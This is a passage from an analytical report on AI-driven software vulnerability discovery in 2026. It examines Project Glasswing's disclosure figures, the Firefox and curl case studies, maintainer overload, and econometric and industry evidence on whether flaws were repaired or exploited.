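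Some of these changes may have made security worse. Rabbi and colleagues ran Semgrep, an automated scanner, on each project before and after the proposed change. In 104 of the 675 requests (15.4%), the change added at least one new warning. The most common warnings were about search patterns that an attacker could use to make a program hang, followed by ways to run commands on the machine and to reach files that should be off limits.

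Reviewers do not seem to have screened out the changes that added scanner warnings. Based on the researchers' figures for each agent, about 51 of the 354 merged requests (14.4%) added a warning, as did 29 of the 219 refused ones (13.2%). Scanner warnings are often false alarms, and the researchers did not confirm that attackers could use these weaknesses. But if most of the warnings were real, projects accepted flawed security changes about as readily as sound ones. The study did not compare these changes with ones written by people, who also make such mistakes.

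### Whether review keeps up with new flaws

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. If AI-written code contains as many flaws per change as human code, a company that triples its code changes also triples its new flaws. Review would have to catch a much larger share of those flaws to keep customers as safe as before.

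Suppose programmers submit 100 changes a month, ten contain a flaw, and reviewers catch five of those. Five flaws a month reach customers. If programmers submitted 310 changes with the same flaw rate, 31 would contain a flaw, and reviewers would have to catch 26 of them, or 84%, to keep the number reaching customers at five.

Evidence on the flaw rate of AI-written code is thin. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran AI-text detectors on a collection of known bugs and classed 10.79% of those taken from the US government's vulnerability database as probably AI-written. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all code from the same period AI wrote. AI-written code was more likely than human code to contain a known flaw if AI wrote 5% of the code, but less likely if AI wrote 20%. The detectors also make mistakes.

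*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, describes a study by Liu and colleagues of AI-written commits in thousands of GitHub projects. A substantial share of the problems those commits introduced remained in the latest version of the code. Most were signs of poor design rather than security flaws, so the result is better evidence that problems get through code review than that AI makes software easier to attack.

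Human review was never very good at catching security flaws. *iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that only about 1% of review comments concern security. The researchers built an AI reviewer for the Chinese technology company Huawei that first looks for features such as memory allocation, then checks only for the kinds of flaw that such code can contain. This limits false alarms, which the researchers found added to programmers' work. In live use, programmers accepted 84% of its comments at best, and they may not have repaired the flaw each time they accepted a comment.

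In a test on Huawei's code, the tool had an F1 score of 64%, well ahead of the alternatives, and it pointed to the right place in the code about 48% of the time. The test included only flaws that human reviewers had found. The score measures how well the tool finds flaws that people already catch, and the tool could be better or worse at finding the ones they miss.

General-purpose AI reviewers find different things from human reviewers. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT made 1,290 comments, of which 1,189 matched nothing a human reviewer had written. Some of the unmatched comments were too generic to act on. An AI reviewer can therefore add to human review, but using it as a replacement is risky. Replacement appears to be happening in some places. He and colleagues saw human review shrink as automated review spread, and Bodkin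 and colleagues found that people were writing fewer review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects.

The backlog model gives a rough idea of how much growth a team can absorb. In the worked example, the backlog became permanent only when new flaws rose from 10 a month to more than 40. If new flaws grew in line with the number of pull requests at He and colleagues' company, they would rise to about 31 a month, and a team of the same size could still cope. But the changes there also became longer. If flaws grew with the number of lines instead, they would rise to roughly 39 a month, almost at the threshold. A slightly higher flaw rate in AI-written code would then make the backlog permanent, while a lower rate or faster repairs would leave room for more growth.

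## Disclosure records and case reports from AI flaw-hunting programmes

The largest AI searches for software flaws in 2026 covered old code already running in banks, hospitals and phones. Anthropic, Mozilla, Google and several open-source maintainers have published enough figures to track the findings at least to the point of a fix.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving a group of technology and security companies its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, Anthropic was worried that the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely. It wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had an equally capable tool. About 50 organizations joined at first, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google.

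Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the programme was adding about 150 organizations from over 15 countries. Many run power, water, healthcare or communications services, or maintain software that others depend on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

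These partners search their own code. Anthropic said that by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, including 400 at the internet company Cloudflare. Outsiders cannot check that total because the partners keep most of the details private.

Anthropic also runs its own scans of open-source software, which had covered more than 1,000 projects by May. Most of the published figures come from these scans, but commentators often treat those figures as results for Glasswing as a whole.

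### From candidate to fix

A finding starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms triage some candidates and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends others straight to maintainers, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for raw findings. It counts a flaw as patched once the project releases a fix.

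Until the disclosure deadline passes, the public sees almost nothing of a finding. Anthropic lists it in a ledger as a hash, a digital fingerprint calculated from the full text. When Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the wording hasn't changed.

Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, recorded the first public counts in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* the day after they appeared. He pointed out that "disclosed" here means reported privately to maintainers. Garrity (2026) analysed the counts again around the start of September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Anthropic (2026) published newer figures on 2 November.

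| | 22 May | About 1 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 (ledger) | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | | 680 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | | 202 | |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the confirmed findings to maintainers, and another 3,225 without outside review. About 28,000 candidates, three-quarters of the total, had been neither reviewed nor reported. About 4,100 confirmed findings had also not reached a maintainer. Some of those are duplicates, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything the firms confirm.

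Reports also arrived faster than fixes. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and counted about 23 new patches a week. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. The patching rate hardly changed, at roughly 24 a week until the end of August and 21 a week afterwards.

### Why "under 1% fixed" is misleading

Garrity calculated that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of the findings (202 of 26,153). But the ledger showed only 2,298 of those candidates as reported, and maintainers had fixed about 9% of these.

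The 202 was probably too low as well, since Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and checked it too little. Part of the gap could also be because Anthropic keeps a flaw's details private for some weeks after a patch and may not mark it as fixed until then. Anthropic had made only two bulk updates to the ledger by that point, so entries could be months out of date.

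Some fixes are missing from both counts because maintainers often repair a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to search for the patch using Claude. In the May figures, 9 of the 97 known patches had no public advisory, and the number of patches Anthropic missed is unknown.

Many deadlines had also not yet passed. Maintainers had 90 days to act on a report, so a flaw that Anthropic reported in August might reasonably have stayed open until November. But the 1,596 flaws reported before 22 May were all more than five months old by 2 November. Even if all 629 counted patches were for flaws in that group, only 39% of the group would have a fix. Duplicates in the 1,596 and uncounted fixes would raise that figure, but many of those reports have probably passed the deadline without a fix.

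Anthropic said in May that high- or critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That was only six weeks after the launch, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them. The average covers only patched flaws and leaves out the slow ones, so the eventual figure will be much higher.

### How good the reports are

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed by November, compared with 90.6% of an earlier group that Claude had rated high or critical. These rates are high for automated reports, but they count as confirmed both duplicates and flaws that a project will never fix, for instance because the faulty code lies outside what the project promises to protect. A maintainer might call such a report a false alarm.

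Garrity doubted the confirmation rate because the ledger held more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weak evidence, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new hash, and a duplicate can be a real flaw. Duplicates had, however, inflated Anthropic's totals. Three of them, including the number of reported flaws, were lower in November than in October because Anthropic had found that many reported findings were copies of others.

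The severity ratings are less reliable. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Anthropic says this is because maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. That explanation is reasonable, but maintainers with many reports and little time need to know which flaws matter most in their project.

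The outside firms seem to agree with Claude much more. They gave the same severity as Claude to 88% of the 1,868 ledger findings they rated, and rated 76% high or critical, compared with Claude's 77%. But Anthropic prioritizes reporting severe flaws, so findings that the firms downgraded may be missing from this comparison. The May figures are a better guide because they cover everything the firms had reviewed. The firms agreed with Claude's rating on only 62.4% of the 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical.

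Some reports arrived too late to help. Garrity found 18 published findings that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. An earlier VulnCheck analysis described a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the startup AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity argues that the longer Anthropic holds its findings, the more of them will already be fixed when it reports them. Users benefit from the earlier fix, but the second report still takes up the maintainers' time.

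### Firefox: 423 fixes in a month

Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4, on Firefox's code, but they produced too many false alarms to be practical. This changed with agents that could write and run a test to check whether a suspected flaw was real. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains how Mozilla's engineers built such a system on top of their existing fuzzing infrastructure. They started with a few supervised searches using Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, then ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file.

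After finding flaws, Mozilla also had to remove duplicates, record each bug, judge its severity, find someone to fix it, test the fix and get it into a release. It built this process around Firefox, working closely with the engineers who received the bugs. When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla could replace the older model with it without changing the rest of the process.

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that Mythos Preview had found, and rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April it fixed 423 security bugs in total, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and others worked on triage, testing and releases. Mozilla describes "long days over the last few months", so it isn't clear that the team could keep up this pace for a year.

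A flaw rated high would not necessarily let an attacker take over a computer. Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage from a break-in, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to escape it. Mozilla assumes that certain kinds of crash are dangerous and fixes them all, generally without checking whether it can exploit them. This makes the count of severe flaws look more alarming but spares engineers one of the slowest parts of triage.

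Mozilla's case also shows that public records can greatly understate the number of bugs found. Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff under shared CVEs, and in Firefox 150 three CVEs covered 316 of them.

Earlier hardening also helped. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with basic objects that the browser's privileged code relied on, so Mozilla froze those objects by default to stop any code from altering them. Its engineers later saw many attempts at the same trick in the AI system's logs. All of them failed, so the one design change had made an unknown number of separate repairs unnecessary.

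### curl: from five reports to one flaw, and then to 49

The open-source tool curl, maintained by a small team, transfers data between computers, and its library is part of most phones, cars and televisions. Early in 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, closed the programme that paid for security reports after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) dates the next phase, which he calls "high quality chaos", to about March.

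In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl for the project. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent some hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that the documentation already warned about, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 other bugs, and hardly any were false alarms.

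Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Because those tools had the first chance to find the easiest flaws, curl is a hard test for Mythos. Stenberg still thought that AI tools in general were far better than older code analyzers, and that projects that did not use them were leaving flaws for attackers to find.

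Curl had many more flaws than the single one in May suggested. The June release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, one of which had been in the code for 25 years. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes the record to a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. The next release fixed nine, and the October release fixed 22. The three releases fixed 49 flaws, compared with 188 that the project had published in the almost three decades before. The number of flaws in curl may be finite, but five months of heavy searching produced no obvious decline in the number fixed per release.

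Luna Tong, an Anthropic researcher, used the company's new OSS Scanner to find one of the October flaws, which could let a malicious server run commands on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be extremely difficult, but he rated the flaw's severity as high, a level that curl had used only twice since 2021. The team confirmed the flaw within hours of the report on 15 September, cut two weeks from the release schedule and shipped the fix on 14 October.

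So curl could still deal quickly with a serious flaw, but it could not absorb the volume of reports. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg (2026) wrote afterwards that the month was "possibly our best project decision in a long while". They reviewed features, improved the documentation and took holidays. No new company bought a support contract to get help during the break. In August he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited from the break, but he said he would be surprised if they had.

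The relief did not last, and since 26 October curl has asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where more people can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of past reports were rated below "high". Stenberg admits that public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws. He would like to ignore the least important ones, many of which depend on combinations of options that nobody uses. But if curl refuses a CVE for a real flaw, another body in the CVE system can assign one anyway.

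### Maintainers who asked for fewer reports

Reports of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, have followed a similar pattern. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who works on the kernel's security list, as saying that the list received two or three reports a week two years ago. That rose to about ten a week because of AI-written nonsense, and has been five to ten a day since the start of 2026. Tarreau said that most reports were now correct and that the team had brought in more maintainers. The list was also receiving duplicate reports every day for the first time.

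In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026). Researchers were running the same tools on the same code, and because the list is private, as Tom's Hardware explains, they couldn't see which flaws others had already reported. Maintainers spent their time forwarding messages and pointing to fixes that were weeks old. According to the kernel's new documentation, most of the bugs sent to the security team are ordinary bugs that reporters have mistaken for security flaws. This doesn't contradict Tarreau, because a report can correctly identify a bug but overstate its importance.

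The duplicates are further evidence that independent rediscovery is becoming more common, so a private list protects users less than it used to.

In response to these complaints, Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings, as described in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Slower reporting gives the volunteers time but leaves more flaws open to rediscovery. The average project on Anthropic's November list had received between seven and eight reports and produced fewer than one counted patch.

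### Fixes written by AI

Maintainers increasingly want a patch with each report. Torvalds told people who find bugs with AI to "create a patch too", and Stenberg asks for one even if it is imperfect, because a patch that gets 80% of the way is still useful. Anthropic's policy is to include a candidate patch, labelled with its source, when its tools produce one. By June many Glasswing partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches for their own software.

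According to SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind’s New AI Agent Finds and Fixes Vulnerabilities*, Google credits its flaw-hunting agent, Big Sleep, with finding a critical flaw in the SQLite database and thwarting attempts to exploit it. Claims of a prevented attack are rare, and this one depends on Google's own account. CodeMender, which Google announced in October 2025, also writes repairs, and it rewrites working code to remove whole classes of flaw. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, including one project with 4.5 million lines of code.

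Those 72 fixes are a better measure of progress than thousands of candidates, because a merged fix is already past the steps where most findings wait. But they amount to only about three a week. Google has since used both tools on its Chrome browser, and its *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes new funding to help maintainers turn findings into released fixes.

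Companies that repair their own code can move much faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic reported that customers of its scanning product, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after launch, using the public model Claude Opus 4.7. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws from Anthropic's scans by the same date. Anthropic attributes the gap mainly to companies being able to change their own code without persuading a volunteer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because customers choose which flaws to fix and may start with the easy ones. Outside experts also did not check the 2,100 patches by hand, although they did check those from the AI Cyber Challenge.

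Researchers now check fixes to open-source projects whether or not the projects want them to. Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, researchers immediately use AI tools to look for errors in the fixes and for similar mistakes nearby. An incomplete fix is therefore likely to lead quickly to another report.

### What the projects that coped had in place

Mozilla had paid staff it could move to repairs, tests that could show whether a flaw was real, and a release process that could ship hundreds of fixes, some in small updates between the main versions. The curl project is also well tested, after years of fuzzing and several paid audits, and it responded quickly to the serious flaw in September, but it has very few maintainers. That difference suggests that good tests and releases determine how much each maintainer can get done but cannot make up for having so few.

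Control over incoming reports also mattered. Mozilla ran most of the searches itself, so it could remove duplicates before an engineer saw them and decide where to look next. The curl and Linux teams receive reports from strangers, who choose the timing and don't know what others have sent. Glasswing's partners are in Mozilla's position, which is one reason to expect better results from them than from the open-source scans. Anthropic reports some signs of this, such as a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with more than five times the usual number of patches.

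Companies chose to publicize these cases. A partner that found 2,000 flaws and got stuck repairing them would have little reason to write about it, so the published successes probably overstate how well a typical partner has done.

### Schneier's and Epoch AI's doubts

The security writer Bruce Schneier, who had praised the Firefox work, was much less impressed by the May figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. He also thought there was "something fishy" about data in which almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details.

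Several of Schneier's readers suggested that few patches appeared because maintainers had more reports than they could handle, and the curl and Linux cases support this. Another reader pointed out that without the missing data, Schneier could not know that Mythos was no better. The hashes in Anthropic's ledger partly address the question of trust. They prove that Anthropic had written down a finding by a certain date and has not changed it since, but not that the finding is real. The ledger held only 7,349 entries in November, so most of the 37,966 candidates have no public trace.

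By November, Schneier's tone had changed. In *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026), he quoted a comment that 3% of all critical software flaws ever recorded had been found in the previous month, and added, "It is a new world out there." He was writing about AI in general, so he did not withdraw his claim about Mythos.

Epoch AI raised the same doubt in more detail in June. It concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at building exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AISI, also reports significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. But Epoch AI could not tell how much of the model's success at finding flaws came from its ability and how much from the money spent on using it, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits. AISLE claims that even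 small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, though recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in finding flaws is probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Later evidence supports the first better than the second. Stenberg and Cloudflare both noted how few false alarms there were, but maintainers rated far fewer flaws as severe than Claude did.

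Epoch AI tracks high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux, and counted more than 3.5 times as many in June 2026 as in the busiest month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI warns that part of the increase may come from greater interest in looking for bugs. To separate that from the effect of Glasswing, researchers need to compare its partners with similar organizations outside the programme, as an econometric study has tried to do.

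## Whether repairs and attacks changed after Glasswing

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares Anthropic's first partners for Mythos Preview with Chinese companies, before and after the model's launch in April 2026. Anthropic's terms already barred all companies under Chinese control from using any of its models. Chinese companies make many of the same kinds of product as the partners, such as phones, operating systems and network equipment, and most flaws in their products appear in the same public CVE record. The paper is the best evidence so far on what the model itself changed, because Anthropic, rather than the companies, decided who got it.

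### Thirteen firms with the model and 267 without

The firms with access are the twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, plus IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. None of them could join at the launch or when Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June. Mosk counted the flaws that became public in each firm's products each month from October 2025 to September 2026, and estimated

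log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + b × (1 if the firm has access that month, otherwise 0)

N is the number of flaws. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as size, and the month effect removes anything that affected all firms in the same month. The coefficient b measures how much faster disclosures grew at the firms with access. The estimate of b is 0.784, and e^0.784 is 2.19, so disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more a month at a firm that used to average 29.

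This difference-in-differences comparison assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without Glasswing. The two groups did not diverge significantly in the months before the launch partners got early access. Mosk also repeated the test as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

Chinese disclosures rose from 157 a month to 193, which suggests that the authorities did not tighten disclosure rules in April. Chinese law makes companies report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they share abroad. Tighter rules would have reduced Chinese disclosures and made the effect of Glasswing look too big. Independent bodies can publish flaws without the Chinese maker's cooperation, and the share they published hardly changed.

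Mosk's second comparison group is 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Relative to these firms, disclosures rose by only about 40%. Most of the difference between this result and the one for the Chinese firms is probably due to timing. The second comparison has to stop in May, because some of the 26 firms may have joined Glasswing in June. The gap with the Chinese firms was also modest in April and May, at 27% and 68% above its February level, and ranged from about 60% to 190% in later months.

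### How much of the increase came from Mythos

The 120% includes more than the effect of Mythos, because Chinese firms also had no access to Anthropic's ordinary models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from February onwards, the estimate for Mythos fell to about 63%. That is probably too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos in March and the adjustment counts that month's effect as Opus's.

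The record of who found the flaws raises a further doubt.

| Who found the flaw | Per firm per month, before access | Per firm per month, after access |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own team | 3.9 | 31.9 |
| Somebody outside the firm | 17.9 | 54.0 |
| Unknown | 7.3 | 29.7 |
| Total | 29.2 | 115.5 |

The eightfold rise in flaws found by the firms' own teams is the clearest sign that Mythos had an effect. But outsiders account for about 42% of the total increase, compared with 32% for the firms' own teams. Some of those outsiders may have had access to Mythos, because an engineer at one partner who finds a flaw in another partner's product counts as an outsider. Individuals with no employer on record had no access, yet the number of flaws they found tripled. Most of the growth came from people with no credited flaws in 2024, who may have been using public AI tools.

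From June to September, firms outside the original group also published far more flaws. Oracle went from 28 a month before the launch to 719 a month, more than any of the 13 Glasswing firms. Anthropic did not name the organizations it added, so outsiders can't tell whether Mythos caused Oracle's increase.

The increase included serious flaws. The number in Mosk's high-impact category, which rate above the median for the damage an attacker could do, rose to about two and a half times its previous level. Flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet without an account roughly doubled. So did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, which suggests that the search went beyond the memory errors that AI finds most easily.

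The firms also do not seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. But a firm might wait until its fix is ready before reserving an identifier, so 22 days is not the time from discovery to repair.

### Repairs kept up, for the flaws that became public

In the weak-link calculations, repairs could rise by at most 26% if repair capacity stayed fixed. These firms went well past that limit. Software makers usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so a doubling of disclosures implies that repairs roughly doubled too.

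Mosk also checked whether repairs took longer. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers, records when it reports a flaw and publishes an advisory once the maker has released a fix. Across 658 such flaws, the Glasswing firms did not become slower relative to other makers, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat package open-source software and send fixes on to users. Their security teams did not have Mythos, but their median time to ship a fix for a flaw in a Glasswing firm's software stayed at one day.

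"No measurable slowdown" does not rule out a slowdown. The share of flaws that distributions fixed within 90 days could have fallen from 83% by as much as 11 percentage points without the study detecting it. The share of Zero Day Initiative reports that makers fixed within 90 days has a margin of error of about 42 points in either direction, which is too wide to be useful.

The bigger gap is that both measures cover only flaws that somebody repaired and published, so they miss any flaw still on a firm's private list. Glasswing's partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, while the 13 firms published an estimated increase of about 470 flaws a month. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough because about 50 organizations contributed to the 10,000, but Mosk also concludes that repair may well be the bottleneck for flaws that outsiders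 don't yet know about.

### Outside researchers moved to other firms' code

Many software makers pay outside researchers for valid reports of flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers, all credited with at least one flaw in 2024, and measured how much of their earlier work had been on the Glasswing firms' code. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Researchers' chance of being credited with any flaw in a given month stayed the same, so they did not leave the field.

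Outside reports to the Glasswing firms tripled even as established researchers left, because newcomers arrived in much larger numbers. Even the established researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code found only about one fewer flaw there every two years. Part of the decline may have started before Glasswing, because these researchers' finds in Glasswing code were already slowly falling during 2025.

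If the shift is real, firms that never had Mythos gained something from it, because experienced people spent more time on their code. The payroll company in the earlier example might get a report that would otherwise have gone to Microsoft, though it would also need someone to deal with the report.

### The same number of attacked flaws among twice as many

Mosk measured attacks with two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and a larger one from VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share exploited within three months, which was 1.9% before the launch, also fell by about two-thirds relative to the 26 large firms outside China.

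The fall in the share does not necessarily mean that Glasswing prevented two attacks out of three, because a share can also fall when its denominator grows. The table uses the 13 firms' combined monthly totals.

| | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws made public per month | 343 | 675 |
| Of those, exploited within three months | about 6.5 | about 6.5 |
| Share exploited | 1.9% | 1.0% |

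The share halves even though attackers used as many flaws as before, which Mosk calls dilution. He estimates a fall of two-thirds, but the margin of error easily includes a half, so dilution alone could explain the whole result.

Medical screening has the same problem. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 500 cases of a disease in a year and ten patients die. The next year it screens everyone and finds 1,000 cases, most of them mild, and ten patients die again. The death rate per diagnosed patient has fallen from 2% to 1%, even though the screening saved nobody.

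The fall is largest for zero-days, where it is almost automatic. Many zero-days become public because somebody notices an attack and traces it back to the flaw. When a firm finds a flaw by scanning its own code, almost by definition nobody has caught attackers using it. Adding several hundred such flaws a month therefore lowers the share of zero-days, whatever happens to the attacks.

A scan prevents an attack only if it finds a flaw that attackers would otherwise have found and used. Mosk calls this pre-emption and says it should reduce the number of zero-days, but he found no reduction. The paper's abstract is more positive, stating that AI "helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them". Defenders did find and fix more flaws first, but there is no evidence yet that attackers would have exploited them.

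### An unchanged count does not rule out prevention either

Too few flaws were exploited to show whether exploitation rose or fell. Mosk estimates that flaws exploited within three months fell by about a third compared with the 26 firms, but the range runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. For flaws exploited within one month, the data do not rule out a doubling.

The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, or eight over the two months compared. If Mythos had prevented half of them, the drop to four would be hard to distinguish from chance, which produces four or fewer about one time in ten when eight are expected. Attackers also need time to find a flaw and build an exploit, so most of the zero-days they used in the spring and summer of 2026 probably date from before the launch, and any benefit would come later.

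The paper is more reassuring about Rescorla's warning that publishing flaws helps attackers. Public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' products, much of it written by researchers as demonstrations, rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of flaws disclosed. The extra flaws also scored no lower than earlier ones on a widely used measure of how likely a flaw is to attract attacks. Yet attackers exploited about as many flaws as before. Mosk suggests that they have limited capacity and choose the few flaws with the best return. If so, AI agents that do the attackers' work could remove that limit, and exploitation could then rise.

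The attack results have other weaknesses, most of which Mosk points out:

- There are only 13 firms with access, and Anthropic chose them. With so few, the usual calculations may make the results look more certain than they are, and Mosk treats the fall in the share as suggestive.
- Evidence of attacks on Chinese products arrives late, a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing firms. In the study window, the Chinese group had only eight flaws exploited within three months, against 59 in the other group.
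- Some of the Glasswing firms detect attacks for a living, so part of the record comes from the firms under study. The result was similar when Mosk used only CISA's catalogue.
- The data show when a maker released a fix and say nothing about whether anybody installed it.

Mosk counts each exploited flaw once, whether attackers used it against one bank or 400 companies. The number of successful attacks could therefore have changed a great deal while the number of exploited flaws stayed at 6.5.

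### What VulnCheck and Google counted

Two security companies have looked at the same question across all software, without a comparison group. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) checked 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery against the company's catalogue of exploited flaws and found 14 of them there, or 1.3%. VulnCheck considers this about the same as the overall rate of 1.4% and concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to be exploited. Attackers had exploited one of the 126 published CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic's findings.

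The two percentages are less comparable than they look. The 1.4% is the number of flaws added to the exploited list in the half-year divided by the number published in that half-year, but about 60% of the flaws on the list had been public for more than a month, and some for more than four years. Only around 200 of roughly 35,000 flaws, or about 0.6%, reached the list within 31 days of publication. Many of the AI-found flaws had been public for longer than 31 days, so their rate should be somewhat higher than 0.6%. Even so, by this standard they may be more attractive to attackers than the average flaw, though with only 14 cases their true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

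Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, supports that suspicion. Its analysts found that half of the flaws they classed as probably AI-discovered let an attacker remotely run commands on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. They think this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at important targets. They also warn that public records undercount AI discoveries, which also affects VulnCheck's count of 1,061.

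VulnCheck and Google differ on whether attacks are increasing. VulnCheck found about 200 quickly exploited flaws per half-year, as in 2024 and 2025. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported for The Record. Google's list is much shorter than VulnCheck's, which has 495 entries for six months, a third of them in systems for managing websites. Google's period also includes July and August, and its zero-day count jumped to 22 in August. Without that month, the 2026 average would be nine or ten a month, compared with eight in 2025.

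Google's and VulnCheck's figures agree better about which flaws attackers are using. In Google's figures, zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, while attacks on flaws that were already public rose from two or three a month to about seven. In VulnCheck's, the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, and the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days to 80. Both are consistent with attackers getting faster at using published flaws. Google's analysts suggest attackers may be using AI to work out flaws from their patches.

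Hacktron AI, an autonomous research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and BeyondTrust disclosed it in February. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days and five more groups within a week. Nobody can say whether any of them would have found it without the disclosure, so we cannot use Rescorla's inequality to determine whether disclosing it did more good than harm.

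Google's total and Mosk's flat count can both be right. Mosk's comparison covers flaws published up to May in the products of 13 firms, and the increase Google saw may have come later or in other makers' products. Attackers may also have moved to easier targets, but neither dataset can show that.

### How long a head start lasts

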